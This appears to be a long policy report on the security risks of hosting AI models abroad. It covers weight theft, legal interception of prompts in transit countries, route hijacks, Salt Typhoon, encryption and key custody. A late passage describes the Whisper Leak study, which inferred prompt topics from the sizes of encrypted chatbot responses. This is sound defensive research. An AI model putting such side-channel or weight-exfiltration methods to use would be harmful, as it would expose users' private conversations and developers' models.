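A well-run foreign site may also be safer than a weak domestic one, which is a good reason to move a copy there, but not to add one. In the example above, replacing the 5 percent site with a foreign site at 1 percent cuts the total risk from 13.2 to 9.6 percent. Opening the foreign site while keeping the weak one raises the total. Companies that go abroad for extra computing power are usually adding sites rather than replacing them.

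The age of the model matters more. Open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so someone who steals an older model may gain little over downloading an open one for free. A company could limit its losses by sending only older models abroad, but this would disappoint customers who want the latest one. It also would not reduce the harm from tampering, since a hospital that relies on an old model suffers just as much if someone alters it.

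The argument still holds despite these replies, but the size of the risk varies enormously. Keeping a current frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a country that could profit from stealing it creates a serious risk, much greater than keeping a year-old model at a well-run site in a friendly country.

### Which workloads may go where

Brookings bases its August 2026 paper on a similar distinction. Much AI infrastructure is already abroad, so the paper examines which assets and types of computing belong in which countries, and on what terms. This depends partly on whether an American cloud company or a foreign firm operates the site, and partly on how closely the host country's aims match those of the United States.

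How much a site exposes depends on the work it does. A site that serves a released model needs the finished weights. A training site may also hold training data, proprietary software and unfinished versions of the next model. Brookings is especially concerned about sites that develop frontier models, including those that run models for research. An unreleased model in a research cluster may be worth more to a rival than any model already on sale.

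Brookings also describes a slower way to lose access. If American companies come to depend on data centers in one country, that country's government could use them as leverage in a dispute, and moving the machines would be costly. The paper compares this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, but considers such concentration unlikely for AI data centers.

A host government may regard the same leverage as protection. A country that relies on American models could lose access to them because of sanctions or a company's decision, and having the machines in its territory gives it bargaining power. Brookings counts that power as a risk because it writes mainly from the American perspective.

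The paper sets out questions for a nine-month project and does not yet estimate how likely each harm is or compare individual countries. The project's funder is Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which has data centers around the world.

### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft faced these questions in the UAE before Brookings wrote its paper. In April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati firm G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. A month later Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the deal could include exporting model weights, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. He gave no firm timeline, and the deal needed the US Commerce Department's approval.

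At the time, engineers could not keep weights encrypted while a model was running. Smith estimated that promising methods were at least a year away. As one alternative, Microsoft considered a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area of the data center for AI chips and weights, with restricted entry. It would keep out most of the operator's staff and visitors but offer little protection against police who demand entry or an insider with permission to be there.

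The contract also allowed Microsoft to impose financial penalties on G42, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries, without relying on Emirati courts. This gives G42 a strong reason to guard the weights, but penalties cannot recover a stolen copy. The contract does not bind the UAE's government, though the prospect of penalties might make the government hesitate too, since it backs G42.

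The companies did not publish their safeguards at the time, and some members of Congress doubted that these were adequate. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was worried about Chinese espionage in the UAE and complained that the government had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. Each company had to give security assurances to its own government, but no direct agreement between the two governments covered the transfers. The two governments announced a joint technology framework a year later, in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

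Microsoft has since begun serving models from the UAE, so it must hold copies of their weights there. In November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 megawatts of data center capacity, which G42's subsidiary Khazna will provide. Neither fact shows whether Microsoft built the inner vault or who guards the machines.

### OpenAI for Countries and Stargate UAE

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program to help governments obtain AI infrastructure and services. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the program's first partnership, for a one-gigawatt cluster on the Abu Dhabi campus. G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners, and the UAE agreed to invest in OpenAI's infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI did not say in the announcement where it would keep its weights.

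In a separate 2025 statement on security for the program, OpenAI promised several layers of protection for its models, including hardware-backed security and encryption. It also promised that nobody would gain access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It committed to assessing the risks before each deployment of a new model, and acknowledged that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain sites.

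The approval rule is meant to keep the local operator's staff away from the weights, whereas Microsoft's penalties would apply only after a breach. The rule works as long as OpenAI controls the locks, logins and keys, but it would not stop a host state that entered by force. The risk review is a more dependable defense because it can lead OpenAI not to send a model to Abu Dhabi, where it could be stolen.

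OpenAI's statement contains no RAND security level, deadline or promise of outside inspection, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the company is following it. OpenAI's UAE service does not include GPT-6 models, which is a small clue, but the reason may be security, a shortage of accelerators or a slow rollout.

The Stargate cluster was still unfinished in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Stan (2026) reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the UAE decided to split up the wider campus after Iran named it as a target.

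Spreading the machines across several sites makes it harder for one attack to shut down the whole service. But each site that runs a model needs its own copy of the weights, which conflicts with RAND's advice to centralize them. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by running its most valuable models at only one or two of the sites and older ones at the rest.

OpenAI's business ties with Abu Dhabi have also grown. Lee (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, that the company had signed a series of agreements there. Regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. Investors can gain influence over a company without access to its servers, and RAND's measures for SL4 include vetting investors. A large investment would also give Abu Dhabi a reason to protect OpenAI's models from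 rivals.

### Publicly known leaks

No theft of a frontier model's weights from an overseas data center appears to be publicly known. The best-known leaks happened in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and someone soon posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

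In both cases, the developer had given a copy to outsiders. The leaks support keeping fewer copies, but they are little evidence of how much danger foreign governments pose. Weights should be much harder to copy from a data center that serves the model without letting customers download it than from a researcher's computer.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the firms used distillation, which does not require access to the weights, so keeping every copy in the United States would not have stopped them.

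The lack of any known theft abroad is only modestly reassuring. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A state that steals a model to use it has good reason to keep the theft secret, and the company may never find out.

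## Interception in the states that traffic crosses

The German hospital's prompts cross at least one other country on their way to Abu Dhabi. The government of a country along the way can copy them from a cable without entering a data center or sending the AI company an order. The copied data will usually be encrypted, which limits what the government can learn. Neither the hospital nor the AI company is likely to notice the copying, which is legal in many countries.

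### Targeted interception, bulk interception and unlawful tapping

In targeted interception, a state collects the communications of a specific person or device, usually to investigate a crime. For example, a court may order the monitoring of one suspect's internet connection.

In bulk interception, a state picks cables, or channels within them, and collects the traffic of everyone who uses them. Computers then search the traffic for selectors, such as email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses, and analysts examine only what matches. Intelligence agencies use bulk interception mainly to look for threats they don't yet know about. They can also follow a known person by searching for that person's email address, but they miss any of the person's traffic that travels over other cables.

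Unlawful tapping is interception without legal authority in the country where it happens. Both criminals and foreign spies do this. The spies' own law may permit an operation that is a crime where the cable lies, so a transit state's laws don't limit everyone who might listen there.

### How a request crosses borders

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Their operators use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of IP addresses they can reach. Each operator passes data to the neighbor it prefers, often the cheapest, so nobody plans the whole route. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment on Swedish surveillance, *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), describes data as taking the quickest and cheapest paths "without any meaningful reference to national borders".

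The location of cables limits the choice of route. Most cables between Europe and the Gulf run under the Mediterranean, cross Egypt on land and continue under the Red Sea. One of them, AAE-1, comes ashore in France, Egypt and the UAE, among other places. A country on a side branch of such a cable, like Djibouti, receives only the traffic that uses its branch, while the rest passes offshore. But all traffic between Europe and the Gulf on these cables comes ashore in Egypt, so Egypt is probably the hospital's most important transit state.

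Traffic routes can change without warning. When cables in the Red Sea broke in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted traffic from its Azure cloud, and customers were likely to notice only slower responses. An answer can also return by a different route than the prompt took.

The hospital can use a diagnostic tool to list some of the routers its traffic passes through, but the list doesn't identify the cables, and locating each router is partly guesswork. The hospital also can't choose the route, because it has a contract only with its own internet provider, which hands the traffic to others. Settings such as Anthropic's `inference_geo` restrict where the model runs but don't affect which countries a request crosses.

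A large cloud company can receive the hospital's request in Frankfurt and carry it to the Gulf on its private backbone, the cables it owns or leases. The company then chooses the route, but the cable still crosses Egypt, where majority state-owned Telecom Egypt runs landing stations and the land crossing.

Private links can be tapped too. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart GCHQ were secretly copying data from links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers outside the United States. Google was still encrypting those links at the time.

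### Interception laws in five countries

Britain, Sweden, Germany, Russia and Egypt have laws that require network operators to help with interception. The laws differ in who must approve the interception and how much control the operator keeps.

| Country | Who authorizes collection | Protection for foreigners abroad | What network operators must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Weaker than for people in Britain | Help carry out warrants, and build in capabilities if they receive a notice |
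| Sweden | A special court | Anyone can ask an inspectorate to check for unlawful interception | Bring cable traffic that crosses the border to agreed handover points |
| Germany | The head of the foreign intelligence service, with review by an independent council. A ministry and a commission if one end is in Germany | The constitution protects them, and EU citizens have extra safeguards | Give access when they receive an order |
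| Russia | A court, but the operator need not see its order | Formally the same as for Russians | Install equipment that gives the security service direct access |
| Egypt | A judge, under the constitution | The constitutional guarantee is not limited to citizens | Provide equipment and software for the military and security agencies |

Under the British *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the main purpose of a bulk interception warrant must be to obtain "overseas-related communications" or data about them. These are communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive. The minister must also consider the warrant proportionate and necessary for national security. The hospital's doctors are outside Britain, so their prompts qualify if they cross a British cable.

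A prompt from London to a model in Virginia is harder to classify, because no person receives it. British agencies might still collect it along with other traffic. They would need a further warrant to search the collected content for someone they know to be in Britain, but the German doctors don't have that protection.

Sweden's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, needs a permit from the Foreign Intelligence Court to intercept cable traffic. Each permit lasts up to six months, and the FRA's application must state its purpose, the cable channels it wants and at least the categories of selectors. A separate inspectorate then gives the FRA access only to the channels that the permit covers. The FRA may not collect communications between two people in Sweden, though the government admits that the agency can't always separate these from other traffic at first.

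People of any nationality can ask the inspectorate to check whether the FRA has intercepted their communications unlawfully. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the inspectorate handled 132 such requests between 2010 and 2017 and never found a violation. Outsiders can't tell whether that reflects good conduct or weak checking.

Sweden changed these rules in 2026. In June, parliament repealed the FRA's duty to notify people whose personal details it had used as selectors, a procedure the agency had not used as of 2010. An August amendment, *Lag om ändring i lagen (2008:717) om signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), lets the FRA collect signals whether they are in transmission or stored. Another new act in the same statute book suspends much of the ordinary oversight during war or danger of war and requires a check afterwards.

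Germany's constitutional court ruled in May 2020 that the constitution's guarantee of private telecommunications also protects foreigners abroad. A 2021 reform therefore required an independent council to review the foreign intelligence service's surveillance orders before they take effect. The hospital's traffic falls under a different law because one end of it is in Germany. In October 2024 the court found fault with that law's rules on monitoring for cyber threats and gave parliament until the end of 2026 to replace them.

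Much of Germany's international traffic passes through DE-CIX in Frankfurt, one of the world's largest internet exchanges, where networks hand data to one another. Its operator sued over orders to copy traffic for the intelligence service, arguing that the copies included domestic communications. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed the case in May 2018, holding that the operator had to comply and could not invoke its customers' right to secrecy. An exchange therefore has little power to stop an order on its customers' behalf, even if it doubts that the order is legal.

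In Russia, telecom operators must pay for and install equipment known as SORM, which connects their networks to the security service, the FSB. Officers need a court order but don't have to show it to the operator, and they can start collecting without the operator's help. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this arrangement violated the right to privacy, partly because direct access makes it easy to skip the court order. A 2016 law also requires operators to store the content of communications for up to six months.

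Egypt's constitution requires a reasoned judicial order to monitor communications. Article 64 of the country's 2003 telecommunications law requires operators to provide, at their own expense, whatever the armed forces and security agencies need to exercise their legal powers. No official review comparable to Sweden's is public, so it is unknown how often Egypt copies traffic that only passes through the country.

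On paper, Russia and Egypt both require a judge to approve interception, so a country's authorization rules are a poor guide to how well it protects foreign traffic. Sweden's safeguard is stronger because its inspectorate controls the connection, whereas Russia's FSB can start collection itself.

### The two Strasbourg judgments

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the British and Swedish systems on 25 May 2021. It accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, but required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning checks at every stage from choosing cables to deleting the data.

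The requirements follow the order in which an agency works:

1. A body independent of the government must authorize the operation. It need not be a court, but it must know the purpose, the cable channels and at least the categories of selectors.
2. The agency must justify every selector linked to an identifiable person, record its reasons and obtain separate internal approval.
3. An independent authority must supervise the whole process and be able to judge whether each step is necessary and proportionate.
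4. Anyone who suspects interception must have an effective remedy. If the state doesn't notify people, the reviewing body must be independent and able to order it to stop unlawful collection and destroy the data.

An agency that shares data with another country must also make sure the recipient has safeguards against abuse, though these need not be as strong as the sender's.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier system lacked independent authorization. Warrant applications did not include categories of selectors, and the agencies did not need prior internal approval for selectors linked to individuals. By the time of the judgment, Britain had replaced the system with the Investigatory Powers Act (Voorhoof, *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, 2021). Judicial commissioners now review a minister's decision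 before a bulk warrant takes effect.

Sweden did better on authorization, because its special court already reviewed permits. Sweden still violated the right to privacy because it had no clear rule on destroying material without personal data, no requirement to consider privacy before sharing intelligence abroad, and no adequate independent review afterwards. The Council of Europe's *Committee of Ministers ends its supervision of a case* reports that a 2024 reform dealt with all three problems.

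Some critics called the judgments a "grand normalization of mass surveillance", and the commentator on the Swedish case in Verfassungsblog (2021) found that more accurate than calling them a win for privacy. The objection has force because an agency can meet every requirement and still collect the traffic of people it has no reason to suspect. But the checks may limit what the agency does with the data, and they matter to foreigners too. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the court held that Britain must respect the privacy of people abroad when it intercepts their communications on British territory.

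A German patient could therefore bring a case against Britain or Sweden. Egypt has never belonged to the court's system, and Russia left it in 2022.

### Traffic that takes the wrong route

BGP relies heavily on trust, so if an operator announces addresses that belong to someone else, other routers may accept the claim and send their traffic to that operator. Engineers call this a route hijack, whether the cause is malice or a typing error. In a route leak, an operator passes genuine routes to neighbors that should not receive them, which can also divert traffic.

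Lawfare's *Cybersecurity and Rerouting of Internet Traffic to Chinese Servers* reports that China Telecom announced false routes for about 18 minutes on 8 April 2010, directing American and other foreign traffic through China. A US congressional commission reported that the routes covered about 15 percent of the internet's destinations. Craig Labovitz of the security firm Arbor Networks told eWEEK that the incident had not diverted 15 percent of internet traffic. Both statements can be true because some destinations receive very little traffic and many routers would have kept using the correct routes.

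It is easier to show that traffic was diverted than to show that someone meant to divert it. In a 2018 paper for the US Naval War College, Chris Demchak and Yuval Shavitt accused China of using China Telecom's routes to intercept traffic. The routing analyst Doug Madory confirmed that some traffic had been misrouted but did not claim to know the motive, according to CircleID's *China Telecom Accused of Misdirecting Internet Traffic* (2018). In one leak he described, a South Korean provider announced more than 300 of the American carrier Verizon's routes for little more than a minute. The Internet Governance Project's *The folly of treating routing hijacks as a national security problem* (2018) objected that the accusation ignored how good internet providers had become at handling such incidents.

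The House Select Committee on China repeated the accusation in August 2026 in *Stranger Pings*, a report on Chinese state-owned carriers in the United States. The committee counted 108,891 hijacks between January 2018 and May 2025 in which networks associated with China or Hong Kong announced American addresses, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup*. The committee conceded that some might be the result of errors or poor management. China Telecom's American subsidiary keeps no logs of traffic flows, so investigators could not reconstruct what happened to the diverted data. The total is good evidence that false announcements are common, but it doesn't show how many were spying operations.

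A diversion would expose the hospital's traffic to agencies in a country that neither the hospital nor its provider expected, perhaps for only a few minutes. Operators can reduce the risk by checking cryptographically signed records of who may announce which addresses. A newer system called ASPA also verifies the path between networks and helps prevent route leaks, according to Cloudflare (2026). These checks protect traffic only where operators use them, and they don't stop a state from copying data on the correct route.

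### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. In 2024 investigators discovered that it had broken into American telephone and internet carriers. The hack affected at least nine major providers, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the wider campaign hit hundreds of companies. T-Mobile largely escaped because its staff spotted the intruders early. Its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised machine in a data center near Seattle.

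The hackers also reached the systems that carriers use for court-authorized wiretaps, according to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026). A 1994 US law, CALEA, requires carriers to be able to carry out these wiretaps. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed in November 2024 that the group had stolen call records, read the private communications of some people in government and politics, and copied information covered by law enforcement orders. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

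A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks, but the agency withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the attack. His claim is uncertain, at least for one weakness in the report, an old signaling protocol called SS7. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not use SS7 to enter the networks, although one said it had helped their early reconnaissance.

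China rejects the American findings, and its foreign ministry has dismissed allied reports on Salt Typhoon as disinformation. Li Yan, of a state-run research institute in Beijing, argued that the House committee had found no causal link between the Chinese carriers and the attack. His criticism is fairly consistent with the committee's evidence, since the committee did not allege that the carriers' American staff knew about the campaign. But it does little to rebut the separate evidence US agencies cite in attributing the break-ins to China.

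### The case against built-in access

Security researchers have long argued that a system for lawful interception endangers everyone on the network. It gives access to many people's communications from one place, and operators design it so that customers won't notice. An intruder who takes control of it can intercept as widely and secretly as the police can. A warrant requirement offers no protection, because the system will execute the intruder's commands without one.

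A Greek case supports this argument well. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used interception functions in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. The Salt Typhoon break-in is weaker evidence, because there is no public proof that the hackers got in through wiretap systems, and they could have stolen call records without those systems. But the systems did make the break-in more damaging.

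Governments reply that operators should secure interception systems rather than abolish them, because without them the police could not carry out lawful wiretaps. In January 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled, in line with this argument, that CALEA already obliged carriers to protect their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling in November 2025, under new leadership. The withdrawal weakens the governments' argument in the United States, where carriers must still provide access for wiretaps but no longer have the broad security duty that the commission had announced.

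Governments also argue that they need bulk interception. The Netherlands told the Strasbourg court that agencies often don't know where a threat comes from, so they can't pick targets in advance. Norway argued that agencies need bulk interception to find hostile cyber operations, a description that fits Salt Typhoon. These are good reasons for some interception, but they don't show where the equipment should be. A few guarded collection points at the border, as in Sweden, should be easier to defend than equipment inside every operator's network.

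After the break-ins, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, which lets a provider open messages when a court orders it to. This would protect messages crossing a tapped cable but leave the provider with a point of access that hackers could also attack.

### What is known about AI traffic

No government has publicly confirmed intercepting AI prompts in transit, and no known leaked document describes a program for doing so. The House committee warned that Chinese intelligence services might be able to see prompts that travel over the Chinese carriers' equipment, but it did not report any case of this happening.

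The laws make no general exception for AI traffic. Swedish law covers electronic signals from any service that cross the border by cable, and the British definition includes a doctor's prompt to an AI model as well as an email. Agencies that copy whole channels of a cable therefore almost certainly collect some AI traffic. Official figures can't confirm this because they cover warrants, inspections or complaints and don't break collection down by online service.

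It is also unknown how useful the agencies find this traffic. Encryption normally hides the prompt and the name on the user's account, so an agency can't search for either. It can still see IP addresses and the size and timing of the traffic, which may reveal something about the user. The European Court of Human Rights was not persuaded that collecting such metadata is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. An agency may also store the encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

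Model weights also cross transit states when a company copies a model to a new site. No public report describes a transit state capturing them. The company controls both ends of the transfer, so it can encrypt the files with its own keys before they leave. It can also avoid the cables by flying an encrypted drive to Abu Dhabi, though customs officers could seize the drive. Inference traffic has to use the network when a user, such as a hospital, needs an answer within seconds.

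## What encryption protects and what encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption is the main protection for the hospital's prompts against the states they cross on the network. A government that copies them from a cable in Egypt gets scrambled bytes that it almost certainly can't decode today. But the server in Abu Dhabi still has to decrypt the prompt, and the pattern of the encrypted messages can reveal something about the conversation.

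### What TLS hides from a transit state

TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, does three things for each connection:

1. The doctor's browser and the server agree on a secret key. They exchange public values, and each side computes the same key from them. Someone who copies the whole exchange can't work out the key with any existing computer.
2. The server proves its identity with a certificate. This is a signed statement, from an organization that browsers trust, that a public key belongs to a certain domain name.
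3. Both sides use the secret key to encrypt everything that follows and to detect any changes on the way.

In the current version of TLS, the two sides normally create a fresh key for each connection and then delete it. So if the UAE later seizes the server, the server's long-term key won't decrypt traffic that another state recorded earlier.

TLS hides the prompt, attached files, the answer and the user's login details. The transit state can still see the IP addresses, size and timing of the traffic. It can usually see the server's domain name too, because browsers send it unencrypted so that a machine hosting many sites can present the right certificate. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name if both sides support it. From the visible data alone, an observer might learn that a cancer clinic began using a particular AI service in March and sends it most of its requests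 before the morning rounds.

A state that can't break the encryption may try to impersonate the server, which requires a certificate that the browser accepts. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created a false one for Google. Someone then used it to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, most of them in Iran. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government certificate that would have allowed the same kind of interception, and the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Safari blocked it. Browsers now generally require certificates to appear in public logs, so a false one is easier to spot. Impersonation is riskier for a state than copying traffic from a cable, because it leaves evidence on the victim's side.

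### Recorded traffic and quantum computers

A transit state can also store encrypted traffic and wait for a quantum computer powerful enough to decrypt it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Such a computer could recover the secret key from the public values that the two sides exchanged. It would be much less effective against the cipher that encrypts the messages, so the key exchange is the part that urgently needs fixing.

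The danger of someone recording encrypted traffic now and decrypting it later depends on how long the data stays sensitive. A hereditary disease mentioned in a prompt could still matter to the patient's children in 2060. Model weights become outdated much sooner, so a state that records an encrypted transfer of weights in 2026 and decrypts it in 2036 will have a ten-year-old model.

The fix is post-quantum key exchange. Most browsers use a hybrid method that combines a classical key agreement with ML-KEM, a newer method standardized by the US agency NIST. An attacker has to break both to get the key. Cloudflare, whose network handles a large share of the world's web traffic, measured support among its visitors at under 3 percent at the start of 2024 and over 60 percent in February 2026. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*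 (2026), the company put the share of human connections with this protection at 73 percent by December.

That figure matters to the hospital because OpenAI receives requests through Cloudflare. But it covers only the connection from the visitor to Cloudflare's edge. The edge opens a separate connection to the server behind it, and in September only about 15 percent of the customer servers that Cloudflare scanned supported the hybrid method. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) warns against subtracting one figure from the other, since the visitor figure counts requests and the server figure counts machines. A few servers that support the hybrid method might handle most of the traffic. The figure for human visitors also leaves out hospital software that calls a model automatically, which may use older encryption libraries than a browser.

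Certificates still use classical signatures. Replacing these is less urgent than replacing classical key agreement, because forging a certificate in 2036 won't decrypt traffic recorded in 2026. Cloudflare's documentation also distinguishes post-quantum key agreement, which protects recorded traffic, from post-quantum signatures, which protect live systems once quantum computers can forge classical ones. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for completing both changes from 2029 to 2027.

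On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM in theory. At the key sizes in use, the algorithm is far slower than previously known attacks, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). A review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least 10^301 operations. The group also thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack.

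Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations that use ML-KEM to keep using it, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack. On 2 December three US agencies issued a statement on recent advances, and eight companies backed a faster move to the NIST standards. So the hospital should still switch to the hybrid method. A large quantum computer would break the classical method, but nobody knows a practical way to break ML-KEM. If someone finds one, the hybrid method will still be as strong as the classical one.

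### Who holds the keys to stored data

The keys that protect a TLS connection last only as long as the connection, but the keys for stored prompts and files must last as long as the data. Whoever holds these keys can decrypt the data or be ordered to do so. Cloud customers usually have three options for key custody.

| Custody | Where the key is | Order to the provider | Seizure of the drives alone |
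|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-held | In the provider's systems | Produces readable data | Produces encrypted data, if the keys are elsewhere |
| Customer-managed | In the provider's key service, under the customer's settings | Usually produces readable data, unless the customer has already disabled the key | Same |
| Externally held | With the customer or another company it chooses | Produces encrypted data, unless the outside key system cooperates | Same |

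Under any of these options, Germany can still require the hospital to decrypt its own records, wherever the key is kept.

Provider-held keys are the default. They protect mainly against thieves and against a host state that takes the drives, but not against a warrant served on the provider. In January 2026, Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI recovery keys for three encrypted laptops in a fraud investigation in Guam. Microsoft could do this because it had copies of the keys in its cloud.

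Customer-managed keys offer limited protection against legal demands because the provider's service uses the key whenever an authorized program requests data. The hospital creates the key, can see a log of its use and can switch it off, but investigators can demand the data from the provider without asking for the key. The provider may have designed the service so that its staff can't trigger decryption, but the hospital has to take this largely on trust. Switching the key off would stop later access, but if the law forbids the provider to disclose an order, the hospital may not learn of it in time.

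With externally held keys, the cloud provider has to request each key it needs from an outside system. AWS and Google Cloud both offer this. If a German company with no US business runs that system in Frankfurt, an American warrant served on the cloud provider should produce only encrypted files. The German company can refuse a suspicious request if it recognizes it as suspicious. This arrangement also adds a point of failure for the hospital, because an outage in Frankfurt makes its files in the cloud unreadable.

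Keeping encryption keys outside the service works best for archives and backups that nobody needs to process. When a hospital asks a model to summarize a stored letter, the service must obtain the key and decrypt the letter. A legal order to copy new prompts as they arrive could then obtain readable text, even if an earlier order for stored files had not.

An AI company that rents servers in Abu Dhabi can store encrypted weights there and hold the keys in the United States, so that anyone who takes a drive can't read the weights. But the servers can't serve customers until the company releases the keys, and after that the readable weights are in the servers' memory.

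### Why the model needs readable prompts

Apple can store and return encrypted backups without being able to read them, but a model has to compute on the text of the hospital's letter. It converts the text into numbers and repeatedly multiplies them by its weights. An ordinary cipher destroys the relationships between the numbers that this arithmetic depends on, so if the hospital sent encrypted text without the key, it would get a meaningless answer.

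Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is a way to compute on data without decrypting it. It uses ciphers with a special property: operations on the encrypted numbers produce the encrypted result of the same operations on the originals. If E is encryption and D is decryption, then

D(E(a) ⊕ E(b)) = a + b and D(E(a) ⊗ E(b)) = a × b,

where ⊕ and ⊗ are the matching operations on encrypted numbers. The hospital would encrypt the letter, the server in Abu Dhabi would compute an encrypted summary, and only the hospital could read it. A warrant served on the provider would produce nothing legible.

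Computing on encrypted data takes a lot of processing. Each encrypted number contains a little random error for security, and every operation increases it. The server has to keep refreshing the numbers before the error corrupts the result, which is slow. It also has to approximate any functions in the model that aren't built from addition and multiplication.

A 2024 paper on a system called THOR reported running BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) in about ten minutes on one GPU. In early 2026, the Cachemir paper reported just under 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. At 100 seconds a token, a 300-token summary of the hospital's letter would take more than eight hours. An ordinary GPU server can generate the same summary in seconds. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as the Llama model, although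 it doesn't use all of them for every token.

FHE would hide the hospital's patient data from the UAE, but it would not protect the AI company's weights, which the server usually keeps in readable form. The company also could not check prompts for abuse. For now, services that need to limit the operator's access to readable data use isolated hardware instead.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

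In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email from 22 organizations and more than 500 people around the world. US investigators linked the group to China. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

The attackers had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which identify the user requesting data. With it they could forge tokens for other people's accounts. The key dated from 2016 and was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed it to work for government and business email too. Microsoft's servers then decrypted the messages and delivered them to the attackers, who had not broken any cipher or intercepted the messages on a cable.

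The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had allowed the intrusion. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The State Department discovered the break-in because it had paid for more detailed logs, which many other customers didn't have, and written its own alert for unusual access.

A signing key controls who may request data and is separate from the encryption key, which controls whether the data is readable. Customer-managed encryption would probably not have stopped Storm-0558, because the email service would have used the customer's key to answer a request that looked legitimate. An external key system would have had the same weakness unless it checked the user's identity independently. The same kind of forgery against an AI service could expose a hospital's saved conversations, or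 the model weights if the attacker forged an administrator's credentials. The attack would work from any country, so the server's location would hardly matter.

### How an encrypted answer can reveal its topic

Encryption leaves a side channel, information that leaks through size and timing rather than content. AI chatbots are unusually prone to this because they generate an answer one token at a time and typically send it in small pieces as they go. With the ciphers that TLS normally uses, each encrypted piece is longer than the original by a fixed amount:

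size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + constant.

An observer can therefore track how the lengths of the pieces change over an answer. Answers to similar questions tend to produce similar patterns. Using such patterns to infer what people are doing is called traffic analysis, and it requires no flaw in TLS.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the pattern of encrypted traffic reveals the topic of a prompt. They wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software on part of the encrypted traffic and tested whether it could identify the money laundering conversations, including versions of the question that were not in its training data.

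Their main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 100 percent if the software ranks every sensitive conversation above every ordinary one. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on their data. They report that the software exceeded 98 percent on 17 of the 28 models, but their detailed results show only 13 at 98 percent or higher, and 17 above 97. It scored 82 to 84 percent on Google's Gemini models and 71 to 78 percent on Amazon's Nova models.

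These scores are strong evidence that the leak exists and affects most providers. They are weaker evidence of how well a government could watch for political dissent or a type of illness, because the 100 test questions were all variations on one question. The researchers also tested only isolated questions, and they note that long conversations might leak more. Busy networks, however, could obscure the pattern.

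### False alarms when sensitive conversations are rare

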